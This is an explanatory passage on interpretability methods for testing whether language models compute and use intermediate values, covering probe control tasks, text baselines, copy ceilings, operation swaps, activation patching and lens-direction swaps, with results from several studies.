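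The failure with two invented facts did not reflect a general inability to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can produce such a spurious failure, just as memorization can produce a spurious success. The same could happen in an arithmetic test that replaces the equals sign, the operators and the digits all at once. If the model fails, the researcher won't know which change caused it, so it is better to remove the equals sign first and keep the rest of the expression familiar.

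## Checking that a probe reads a computed value and not the inputs

A probe that outputs 9 at the closing bracket of "(7 + 2) * 4" can't be detecting the final answer, 36, but it may still be adding copies of 7 and 2 that it finds in the model's activations. It may also have memorized which labels go with which tokens.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for memorization. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word got one of the 45 labels at random and kept it in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only learn them by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.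 The selectivity of a probe is the gap between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The linear probe and the large MLP did equally well on the real labels. But the MLP was so good at memorizing that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo's states contain. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorizing much harder.

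Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to recognize from the first layer, which helps the probe there. Similarly, a probe for 9 could be more accurate in any layer where the operands are easy to recognize.

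Later work questioned how much a control score can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is quite unlike the real one because pure memorization is the best strategy for it. For example, "love" always has the same label in the control task, but in English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own method scored 74% on random labels. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another experiment in the study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore suggests that a high control score may not always reflect the probe alone.

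The control should target the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, so they could tell successful states from failed ones at the same position.

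No control of this kind catches a probe that works the value out from copied inputs. A control task for the running example would give every pair of numbers a random label from 2 to 18, so that 7 and 2 might always go with 13. If the state held only separate copies of the two numbers, a linear probe would do badly on this task, because it can't store a label for each pair. But it could still get every real sum right by giving each candidate value v this score:

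score(v) = 2v × a + 2v × b − v²

For 7 and 2, the scores of 8, 9 and 10 are 80, 81 and 80. The true sum always scores highest, because the score of v for inputs a and b equals (a + b)² − (v − a − b)², which is largest when v is a + b. This probe would have high selectivity even though the model had not added the inputs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, given the states. That measure would probably have the same limitation, since the formula above is very compact.

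### Baselines that use only the text

A more direct check is to train the same kind of classifier on the input tokens instead of the model's states. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model computed anything.

In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which kinds of capability a request called for, and got 94% of requests entirely right. A classifier based only on which words each request contained got 83%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and the word-based classifier's to 39%. The misleading requests were the better test, because the words in ordinary requests were usually enough to predict the capabilities.

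How much a model's states add beyond the text also depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a baseline on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For sentiment, the baseline scored 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used the model's states, because a classifier that mostly counts words misreads phrases such as "not bad". For toxicity, the baseline scored 0.90 with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.84 with 500, so it needs as much training data as the probe for a fair comparison.

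Sometimes a researcher can calculate the best score that a shortcut could reach. A forum post, *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, tests whether Qwen2.5-1.5B tracks the state of a login system through a list of events. In cases where only the order determined the final state, a probe was right 80.8% of the time, while any method that ignored order could reach at most 60.4%. So the probe was not just detecting which events had occurred. But it might still have worked out the state itself by combining copies of the events with their positions.

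Text baselines are especially useful for a probe that is meant to detect arithmetic in general. If every arithmetic example in the training set contains "=" and no other example does, a detector of "=" will score perfectly. To separate the two, the set needs all four of these combinations:

| | With "=" | Without "=" |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (7 + 2) * 4 = | Add seven and two, then multiply by four. |
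| No arithmetic | colour = red | The wall is red. |

In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a classifier of this sort on Gemma 2 9B. Their arithmetic items were equations such as "3*1-2=?" and the same equations in words, such as "three times one minus two equals?". Their language items were ordinary texts and questions such as "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?". The classifier used the state at the last token and separated the two groups with 100% accuracy in every layer after the embedding layer, which only looks up each token's starting state.

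Kisako and colleagues argue that differences between tokens can't explain the separation, because the classifier was not perfect in the embedding layer. This argument is weak because most items ended in "?", and in the embedding layer the state at "?" encodes only the question mark. From the next layer onward, attention can bring in information about "=" or "equals" from earlier tokens. A simple rule based on the presence of the sign or the word could probably sort nearly all the items.

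Kisako and colleagues' follow-up test is better evidence. When they gave the trained classifier items such as "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?", it always classified them as language, so it had not just learned to detect "=". But these items require a subtraction, and the classifier also classified GSM8K's word problems as language. They conclude that models represent arithmetic differently in different formats. The classifier may instead have learned to recognize short equations, whether in symbols or words.

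*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Test questions tend to have a standard layout, so a probe can score well by detecting the layout. The study used only linear probes and one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### A copied digit that a probe misses

Text baselines help when a probe succeeds, but a failed probe can also mislead. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin tested this by probing for a digit that the prompt already contains. The prompts were word problems that ended in "Answer:", and the probes read the state at the last token. In an early experiment, a probe for the last digit of the largest number in the problem was right 40.8% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common digit.

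To find out whether the digit was missing from the state or only hard to read, Merin used minimal pairs. From 77 problems, Merin built 137 families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one number. Because the ten prompts were otherwise identical, any difference between their later states had to come from that digit. Merin then subtracted the average state of each family:

difference = state − average state of the family's ten prompts

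Taking the difference removes what the rest of the problem contributes to the state. A linear probe trained on these differences could identify the digit in kinds of problems it was not trained on. The table compares this probe with a standard one, which uses one prompt at a time. Chance accuracy is 0.10, and the last column gives the best result from single prompts after training on many more problems.

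| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe, 5,249 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 |

With 45,249 training problems, the best single-prompt probe reached 0.31 on Ouro-2.6B and 0.52 on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. More data might raise these scores a little, but the gap is wide.

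Merin's explanation is that changing a digit barely changes the state. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation within a family was 5% to 7% as large as the variation between problems. A probe given one prompt at a time has to detect this small difference among the much larger differences between problems.

A failed probe at the end of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. Kudo and colleagues rely partly on such evidence when they argue that models compute sub-answers only while writing out their reasoning, since probes read those values poorly before the reasoning starts.

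A successful probe is no easier to interpret, because a probe that finds a sum may be calculating it from traces of the operands. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the problem, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches." In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified the last digit of that number at the end of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. When Merin varied a colour word instead, the accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00. Since even irrelevant tokens left a readable trace at the end of the prompt, the operands may do so too.

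When Merin used questions that differed only in their numbers, such as "What is 247 plus 580?", the standard probe read both operands with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. A standard probe would probably also find 7 and 2 easily in the running example, "(7 + 2) * 4". For bare expressions like this one, unlike these word problems, a false success is therefore a greater danger than a false failure.

The minimal-pair probe is also limited because it needs other versions of the same prompt. It can show that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a new prompt alone. Subtracting one other version instead of the family average still gave an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.90 across the four models.

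### The copy ceiling

Merin's next step was to calculate how well a probe could do from copies alone. Suppose the state at the closing bracket has the form

state = f(a) + g(b)

where f(a) is whatever the state contains because of the first number and g(b) is whatever it contains because of the second. The model has copied both numbers but has not combined them. A researcher can write each number as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place for that number. A linear probe can give every place in this list any weight it likes, so it can extract from the one-hot codes anything that it could extract from f(a) + g(b). Its accuracy on the codes is the copy ceiling, and only accuracy above the ceiling counts in the model's favour.

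This idea builds on conditional probing, which measures what a state adds to a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Conditional probing* and used it to show that parts of speech are accessible in deeper layers of a network than earlier work had suggested.

For the plain sum of 7 and 2, the copy ceiling can't show whether a probe reads a computed sum or just the inputs. A linear probe can score each candidate answer v as 2v × a + 2v × b − v², which works equally well on one-hot codes of the inputs, so the ceiling is 100% and no probe can exceed it.

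Merin avoided this by using remainders as labels, either the last digit or the remainder after division by 5. The remainder after division by 5 is 4 for 7 + 2 = 9 but 0 for 8 + 2 = 10. A larger first number therefore doesn't always mean a larger label, and a weighted sum of copies can't fit the pattern. In Merin's first study, the ceiling for the last digit of a two-number sum was 0.10, no better than chance.

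Using remainders after division by 5 as labels also removes a clue that last digits would give. The sum and difference of two whole numbers are always both odd or both even, as 9 and 5 are, so the last digit of one narrows down the last digit of the other. In the example, the labels are 4 for the sum and 0 for the difference. A pair's two labels match only when the second number is a multiple of 5, so those pairs can't be used to tell the operations apart.

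The test can also reject a value that the model did compute. If the model added 7 and 2 but stored the result only as a distance along a fixed direction, the state would contain 9 times that direction. This equals 7 times the direction plus 2 times the direction, which has the form f(a) + g(b). Earlier work suggests that models also represent numbers with repeating features, such as the last digit, and those would exceed the ceiling.

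Accuracy above the ceiling shows only that the state combines the two numbers somehow. When Merin gave Ouro-1.4B questions of the form "What is A plus B?", probe accuracy for the sum at the end of the prompt was 0.37 above its ceiling. But accuracy for the difference, which wasn't needed for the answer, was 0.46 above its own ceiling. The state contained a mixture of the two numbers from which a probe could extract either the sum or the difference.

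### The operation swap

An operation swap changes plus to minus to test whether the probe reads a computed value or only the inputs. If the model computes the value in the brackets, its state should favour the sum, 9, in "(7 + 2) * 4" and the difference, 5, in "(7 − 2) * 4". If the state holds only a generic mixture of the inputs, the swap should not change which value it favours.

The procedure for the running example would be as follows:

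1. Write families of expressions in which a and b vary together and everything else stays fixed, once with plus and once with minus. The families need different text before the expression, such as "The tickets cost" or "The box weighs". A different multiplier wouldn't help, because the model reads it after the closing bracket.
2. Record the state at the closing bracket and subtract the family average.
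3. Use linear regression to remove everything that separate copies of a and b can predict. At a later token, also remove what the multiplier and the answer can predict.
4. Group what is left by the remainder of a + b, and measure what share of the variance the group averages explain in families that the researcher held back. Do the same for a − b.
5. Combine the four shares into a single score.

The score uses these formulas:

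D+ = share for a + b minus share for a − b, in plus expressions

D− = share for a − b minus share for a + b, in minus expressions

I = (D+ + D−) / 2

The next table applies them to two invented models. The first follows the operation, and the second favours differences whatever the operation.

| | Sum explains | Difference explains | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, plus | 12% | 4% | +8 |
| Model 1, minus | 3% | 15% | +12 |
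| Model 2, plus | 10% | 14% | −4 |
| Model 2, minus | 10% | 14% | +4 |

I is 10 points for the first model and 0 for the second. A fixed preference for differences lowers D+ by the same amount as it raises D−, so it cancels out in the average.

Merin compares I with N, the average share that the needed value explains. For the first model, N is (12 + 15) / 2 = 13.5 points, so I/N is 0.74. To pass, a model needs a positive D+ and D−, a confidence interval for I that lies above zero, and an I/N of at least 0.30.

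The 0.30 threshold comes from simulations. Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies of the inputs and some generic mixture of them, but no term for the sum or difference. Some mixtures multiplied random codes for the inputs, and others gave every pair of numbers its own random code. The highest I/N from any set was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to 0.30, and none of 420 new sets passed that threshold. The threshold depends on the design of the experiment, so a test of "(7 + 2) * 4" needs its own, based on simulated states for those expressions.

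### A version that failed its own test

Merin's first version of the operation swap compared probe accuracies above the copy ceiling, while the current version compares shares of variance. The first version failed a positive control, a test on a case where the right verdict is known to be yes. In this control, Qwen2.5-7B solved problems with two equations and wrote out the intermediate value. The model must have had that value one token before writing it, and the operands did beat the copy ceiling by 0.25. But *I* was only 0.017, below that version's threshold of 0.05.

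The comparison didn't work because the probe read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the two operands at that token with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. If a state identifies the pair "7 and 2", a probe can recover any function of that pair. Both D values then come out close to zero, because accuracy can't go above 1. Shares of variance don't have this problem, since a value can be perfectly readable and still account for only a small part of the state.

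Merin finalized the new version and its passing threshold before trying it on fresh cases. It passed on Qwen2.5-7B with an I/N of 0.65 and on Mistral-7B with 0.48. Mistral-7B was a late replacement because Qwen2.5-1.5B had solved too few of the problems and Qwen2.5-3B had failed a preliminary accuracy check.

In both passing cases, the value was also the next thing the model would write. These cases show that the swap can detect an upcoming output, but finding 9 at a closing bracket is harder. The result was already unclear three tokens before the models wrote the value, so an unclear result doesn't show that the value is absent.

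Merin tested unwritten values in small models trained from scratch. The swap test detected the value in all five models and gave a false positive in one of 270 simulations. It also detected the value at tokens where the model did not use it, so passing the test is evidence that a value is present, but not that the model uses it.

### The result for Ouro-1.4B

Merin's main application was Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, which runs its input through the same layers up to four times before predicting a token. Some researchers hope the extra loops work as hidden reasoning. When Ouro had to answer GSM8K problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Most of the gain came from the second loop, which also improves Ouro's scores on tests without arithmetic. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the loops compute intermediate values.

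The problems in the probing studies had the form a + b − c. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. Merin supplied the first digit of the answer, "4", and read the model's state at that digit, just before the model predicted the "7".

In the first two studies, the sum a + b beat its copy ceiling by 0.21 and 0.22, and beat the difference a − b in all 24 problem templates. But every problem needed the sum, so a fixed preference for sums could have produced the same result. The third study added a swap, in which a friend either "gave her" more stickers or "took" some of them. After removing the copies and the answer's last digit, Merin found these shares of the remaining variance:

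| | a + b explains | a − b explains |
|---|---|---|
| Friend gave stickers | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Friend took stickers | 0.1% | 0.8% |

I/N was 0.63, well above the threshold of 0.30. The state favoured the value each problem needed, by more than copies or the simulated mixtures could explain.

But the effect is very small. The needed value explained less than 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11% to 15% in the positive controls. On the plus problems, the sum's lead was only 0.2 percentage points.

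That lead shrank further when Merin allowed for carrying and borrowing. In the sticker problem, the tens digits alone give 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, so a first digit of "4" shows that the subtraction borrowed from the tens. This gives information about the last digits that depends on the operation. After Merin removed that information, I/N was 0.57, compared with a threshold of 0.25 from new simulations. The sum's lead on plus problems fell to 0.1 points, and its confidence interval would have included zero at the stricter 99% level.

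The result has a second explanation that no probe can rule out. The answer is a + b − c, so a + b is the answer plus c. A state that encoded 47 and then added back the copied 13 would look the same to a probe as one that encoded 60. The same problem arises at the equals sign in "(7 + 2) * 4 =".

Reading the state before the last number avoids this problem. Merin tried this at the end of the sentence that gives b, before the model had seen c, and the result was unclear. The test would probably have detected a running total as strong as the later signal. The only positive result in Ouro therefore comes from a token where the answer is already half written. In "(7 + 2) * 4", the closing bracket is the equivalent of the earlier position.

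Merin is an independent researcher working alone, and the work is a preprint last revised in November 2026. Nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication. Merin fixed most of the criteria before running the experiments and has published the code, so others can check the choices. Some of those choices were less strict. In the first study, the sum led the best alternative by 0.118, short of the required 0.15. After seeing that result, Merin lowered the required lead to 0.025 for the second study.

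The operation swap has passed its positive controls in two pretrained models, neither of which is Ouro. Whether Ouro uses the sum to write the last digit is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on the state.

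## Checking that the model uses the value

To find out whether a model uses a value in its internal state, a researcher has to change that value inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The usual method, activation patching, copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another.

### Three replacements

For "(7 + 2) * 4 =", a suitable second prompt is "(6 + 2) * 4 =", where the intermediate value is 8 and the answer is 32. The researcher runs the second prompt and saves the model's state at the closing bracket. They then run the first prompt, replace the state at its closing bracket with the saved one, and let the model continue to its answer.

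The first test replaces the whole state at the bracket in one layer. If the model still writes 36, nothing in that state affects the answer, so there is little point in looking for a useful 9 there. If it writes 32, something in the state affects the answer, but it could be a copy of the 6 rather than the sum.

The second test is a clamp, which replaces only the part of the state that encodes the sum. Merin finds this part by averaging the states that share a sum, using expressions that are not in the test. The differences between these averages define a small set of directions, U, and the clamp exchanges the state along those directions only:

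new state = h + U Uᵀ (h′ − h)

Here h is the state in the first run and h′ is the state in the second. Multiplying by U Uᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions, so the 9 becomes an 8 and everything else in the state stays the same.

The third test is a control that exchanges the same number of randomly chosen directions. Any disturbance may change some answers, so the clamp counts as evidence only if it works more often than the control does. It also helps to exchange the copied number's directions alone. The table shows what the model should write in each case.

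| What the model does | Whole state | Sum only | Copied first number only | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds at the bracket and uses the sum later | 32 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Copies the first number to the bracket and adds later, using the copy | 32 | 36 | 32 | 36 |
| Gets the answer from the number tokens and ignores the bracket | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

In the last case, a probe could still find 9 at the bracket. The table assumes that the replacement happens at a layer after the model has formed the sum but before the information later tokens use from the bracket has reached them. Nobody knows in advance which layers these are, so the researcher should try several.

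A single replacement may also not be enough, because later layers can restore the original value. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B, Merin replaced the directions for the answer's last digit after the first loop, and the model wrote the other problem's digit in only 0.9% of pairs. When Merin repeated the replacement after each of the first three loops, the share rose to 91%.

Merin counts a value as used if the clamp changes the answer as predicted in at least 10 percentage points more pairs than the random control, with a confidence interval above zero. If the top of the interval is below 2 points, the value counts as unused. Any other result is unclear.

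### Why the copied number has to come out

The directions for the sum usually contain some information about the operands. With numbers from 1 to 9, a sum of 17 means that the first number is 8 or 9, and a sum of 3 means that it is 1 or 2. The average state for each sum therefore also reflects which first numbers go with that sum. A clamp that replaces the 9 with an 8 may also replace part of the copied 7 with a 6, and the model could then write 32 without using a sum.

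To prevent this, the researcher finds the directions for the copied number in the same way and removes from U everything that lies along them, which is called projecting out the copy. Merin measured its effect on problems such as "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2", where b is the intermediate value and a is the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer immediately, clamping b without projecting out the copy changed the answer to the other problem's answer in 28% of pairs when the clamp was applied at the end of b's equation, and in 35% when it was applied just before the answer. Projecting out the copy reduced these figures to 1% and 3%.

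That comparison exaggerates the role of the copy, because Merin projected out the answer's directions at the same time. This left only 35% to 54% of b's own directions, so the clamp may have missed a value that the model was using. Merin tested for this problem on five small models known to use an unwritten value. When the projection kept 26% to 44% of the value's directions, the clamp detected its use in only three of the five models. In one of the other two, it classed the value as unused, although a clamp without the projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

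The comparison is cleaner on problems where the model wrote out b before the answer. On these problems, the projection removed only the copy and kept 75% to 85% of b's directions, but the share of pairs in which the model wrote the other problem's b still fell from 30% to 2%. Anyone who reports that a clamp had no effect should also report how much of the value the projection left in place.

### A test on a known case

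To check that the clamp can detect a value a pretrained model never writes, Merin used questions that combine two facts. Each prompt gave three worked examples and ended with "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country but writes only the capital.

Merin first replaced whole states to find where the model uses the country. In layers 4 to 12, replacing the state at the last token of the city's name with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the same replacement had almost no effect up to layer 20. By layer 24 it changed every answer, because the model had already computed the capital.

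The clamp exchanged 24 directions that distinguish 25 countries, with the copied city name projected out. Merin tested it on 1,038 cities, exchanging the directions after layers 8, 12 and 16.

| | City's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Replace the country's directions | 79% | 0% |
| Replace the copied name's directions | 0% | 0% |
| Replace random directions | 0% | 0% |

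The clamp's gain over the random control was 0.79 at the city's name, so the model was using the country there. A simple readout also identified the country at the prompt's last token, the "is" just before the answer, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onward. But exchanging the country at that token had no effect. A researcher who probed only that token could easily have concluded that the model was using the country there.

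This is a favourable case for the clamp. The country's directions barely overlap with those of the city's name, so the projection kept 99% of them. A sum overlaps much more with its operands. Merin's number tests in pretrained models used values that the model wrote down. In Qwen2.5-7B, the clamp worked in 61% of pairs when applied one token before the model wrote an intermediate number. It worked in 81% when applied to the written number, which the model needed four tokens later. Both results are close to guaranteed. The evidence for unwritten numbers comes from the five small models, where the clamp without the extra projections, applied eight tokens before the answer, beat the random control by 60 to 98 points.

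The clamp did not settle whether Ouro-1.4B uses the sum that Merin had found just before the answer's last digit. Exchanging the sum's directions between paired problems gave the other problem's digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. But exchanging the directions for the difference, which isn't needed to solve the problem, gave the other problem's digit more often. Merin had not projected out the copies in these tests, so even the 4% may not come from the sum.

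### Do models compute sub-answers before they write them?

Kudo and colleagues argue that models compute sub-answers only while writing out a chain of thought. If so, the written steps are not an explanation added to an answer the model already has.

In their main task, the team gave a model three worked examples and then a problem such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The sub-answer is B = 5 and the answer is A = 6. The model wrote out a chain that repeated the equations, gave B and then calculated A. All values were single digits. The team trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no equation in both sets. They treated a value as computed once a probe got it right more than 90% of the time.

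For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain was right about B 50.5% of the time and about A 17.9% of the time. During the chain, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. In all nine models tested, accuracy on B stayed below the threshold until the chain began, peaking at between 28.9% and 67.4% depending on the model.

The team also replaced the states of one whole equation at a time, in blocks of four layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states of "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed the value of B that the model wrote later, but replacing those of the same equation in the question had almost no effect. In some other models, replacing the states in the question had a weak effect.

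The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A probe can miss a value that is present, as Merin showed with the operands of these same problems. At the last token of the prompt, this type of probe identified one copied operand only 59% of the time, while a comparison of minimal pairs identified it every time. The 90% rule would therefore have wrongly implied that the model didn't have that operand at that point. The replacements show that the chain doesn't depend on an early B, but the model could still have computed B early and then recomputed it from the equation it had just repeated.

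Problems without a chain are a harder test of the claim, because the model has no written sub-answer to use. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of Kudo and colleagues' problems correctly without a chain, so it must have worked out B without writing it down or reached the answer another way. Their probe still stayed below 90%, and its best accuracy for B before the answer was 69.1%.

Merin repeated the task with Qwen2.5-7B. Without a chain, the probe identified the sub-answer up to 58% of the time at the last token of the prompt, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. The state also held more than separate copies of the operands. These results hint at an early sub-answer, but the operation swap gave unclear results at every position. The clamp was too weak to help, for the reasons given above. Merin therefore went back to replacing whole states, which doesn't require finding the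 value's directions.

Qwen treats the space after the equals sign on the answer line as a separate token, and it predicts the answer there. Five tokens separate that space from the end of B's equation: the semicolon, the variable's name, the question mark, the name again and the equals sign. Merin replaced the states at all five tokens after every layer. If these tokens carry the sub-answer forward, the answer should change.

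The choice of problem pairs determines what such a change would mean. Merin first used pairs with the same answer:

- In "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2", b is 5 and the answer is 6.
- In "a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 2", b is 4 and the answer is also 6.

If the five tokens carry b, putting the second problem's states into the first should make the model calculate 1 + 4 and write 5, which is the answer to neither problem. If they carry only the finished answer, the model should still write 6. The same design works for the running example. "(7 + 2) * 4 =" and "(4 + 2) * 6 =" both give 36, so replacing the intermediate value 9 in the first with the 6 from the second should give 6 * 4, or 24.

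Merin then used pairs with the same first number in a's equation but different answers. In these pairs, either a carried sub-answer or a carried answer would make the model write the other problem's answer. The table shows how often the model wrote the predicted number. Each cell gives the figure for pairs that differ in the first operand of b, then the figure for pairs that differ in the second. The only figure for the equals sign alone in same-answer pairs is an upper limit from a smaller pilot.

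| States replaced | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five tokens | 0.3%, 0.2% | 8.1%, 8.3% |
| Only the equals sign | at most 6% | 5.8%, 5.4% |
| The other four tokens | not tested together | 1.1%, 2.0% |
| The operand that differs | 90%, 88% | 99.8%, 99.9% |

The same-answer results are strong evidence that the five tokens don't carry the sub-answer by itself. Replacing the operand that differed between the problems nearly always worked, so a failure of the method doesn't explain these results. The model seems to go back to the operands late in its calculation, since replacing an operand still changed many answers after layer 22 of 28 but hardly any after layer 23.

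The sub-answer might instead have stayed at the last token of b's equation, which is not one of the five. Merin tested this in pairs where that token was the same in both problems. Replacing its state gave the predicted answer in only 6% to 7% of pairs, so the model made little or no use of a sub-answer from there.

The 8% for pairs with different answers is above zero but below Merin's threshold of 10%. After seeing this result, Merin replaced the tokens separately, with no decision rule set in advance, and found that most of the effect came from the equals sign. The equals sign may hold an early form of the answer, or it may hold copies of the operands that the model combines with the first number in a's equation. The pairs share that number, so the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

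What this means for Kudo and colleagues' claim depends partly on where the input ends. Their format treats the answer line as output, so an answer that begins to form at that line's equals sign is still consistent with their claim. Merin's plan counted that equals sign as coming before the answer. Either way, the probe's 58% at the last token of the prompt was misleading as evidence that the model uses the value, because replacing that token's whole state had almost no effect on the answer.

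The re-test supports one of Kudo and colleagues' claims, that Qwen2.5-7B does not carry a separate sub-answer forward when it answers these problems immediately. It doesn't show that the model ever forms b as a separate step, because a memorized table of answers for each set of three numbers would also fit the results. It is still unknown whether the model holds b before it starts writing a chain. Merin tested one of the nine models, on one level of the task, and the whole-state tests used only problems that the model answered correctly.

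### Swaps along lens directions

Researchers can also use a lens to choose what to replace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to assign a direction in the model's state to each word in the model's vocabulary. To exchange one concept for another, the researchers measure how strongly the state points along each concept's direction, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

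On the prompt about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, Claude answered 6 instead of 8 when the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token. Neither word appears in the prompt, so the swap could not have worked by changing a copied word.

The team tried this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along Jacobian lens directions worked substantially more often than swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions.

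The direction for "spider" might contain some information about the number 8, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers where each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests the model used the concept before it had the answer.

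A further experiment shows why a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses. The researchers built a probe direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of what the probe had picked up had little effect of its own.

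The model may also use a concept for one task but not for another. In eight passages whose language was clear but not named, the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A test of whether a model uses 9 should therefore ask for the same output as the original item, because the model may use the value differently to answer a different question.

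The researchers also removed lens directions without replacing them. At each token, they deleted the ten most active directions, excluding those for words the model was likely to write next. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on the two-step prompts from near perfect to near zero. Many tasks that need only classification or simple recall were barely affected. Accuracy on GSM8K problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. This fits Kudo and colleagues' view that written steps help produce the answer, though it doesn't show when the model computes any particular value.

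For arithmetic, the workspace paper reports that activation patching supported the order seen in the lens for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which was 21, then 42, then 49. But its swaps worked poorly on number words. In 192 separate trials, the researchers replaced a country, month, animal or number in a prompt and checked whether the answer followed. It did in 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best on countries. The number words were only weakly present along their lens directions even before the swap, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

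If replacing the intermediate value "9" with "8" leaves the answer to "(7 + 2) * 4 =" at 36, the lens may have the wrong direction for 9. A clamp built from the model's average states for each sum doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so it is worth trying before concluding that the model ignores the value.
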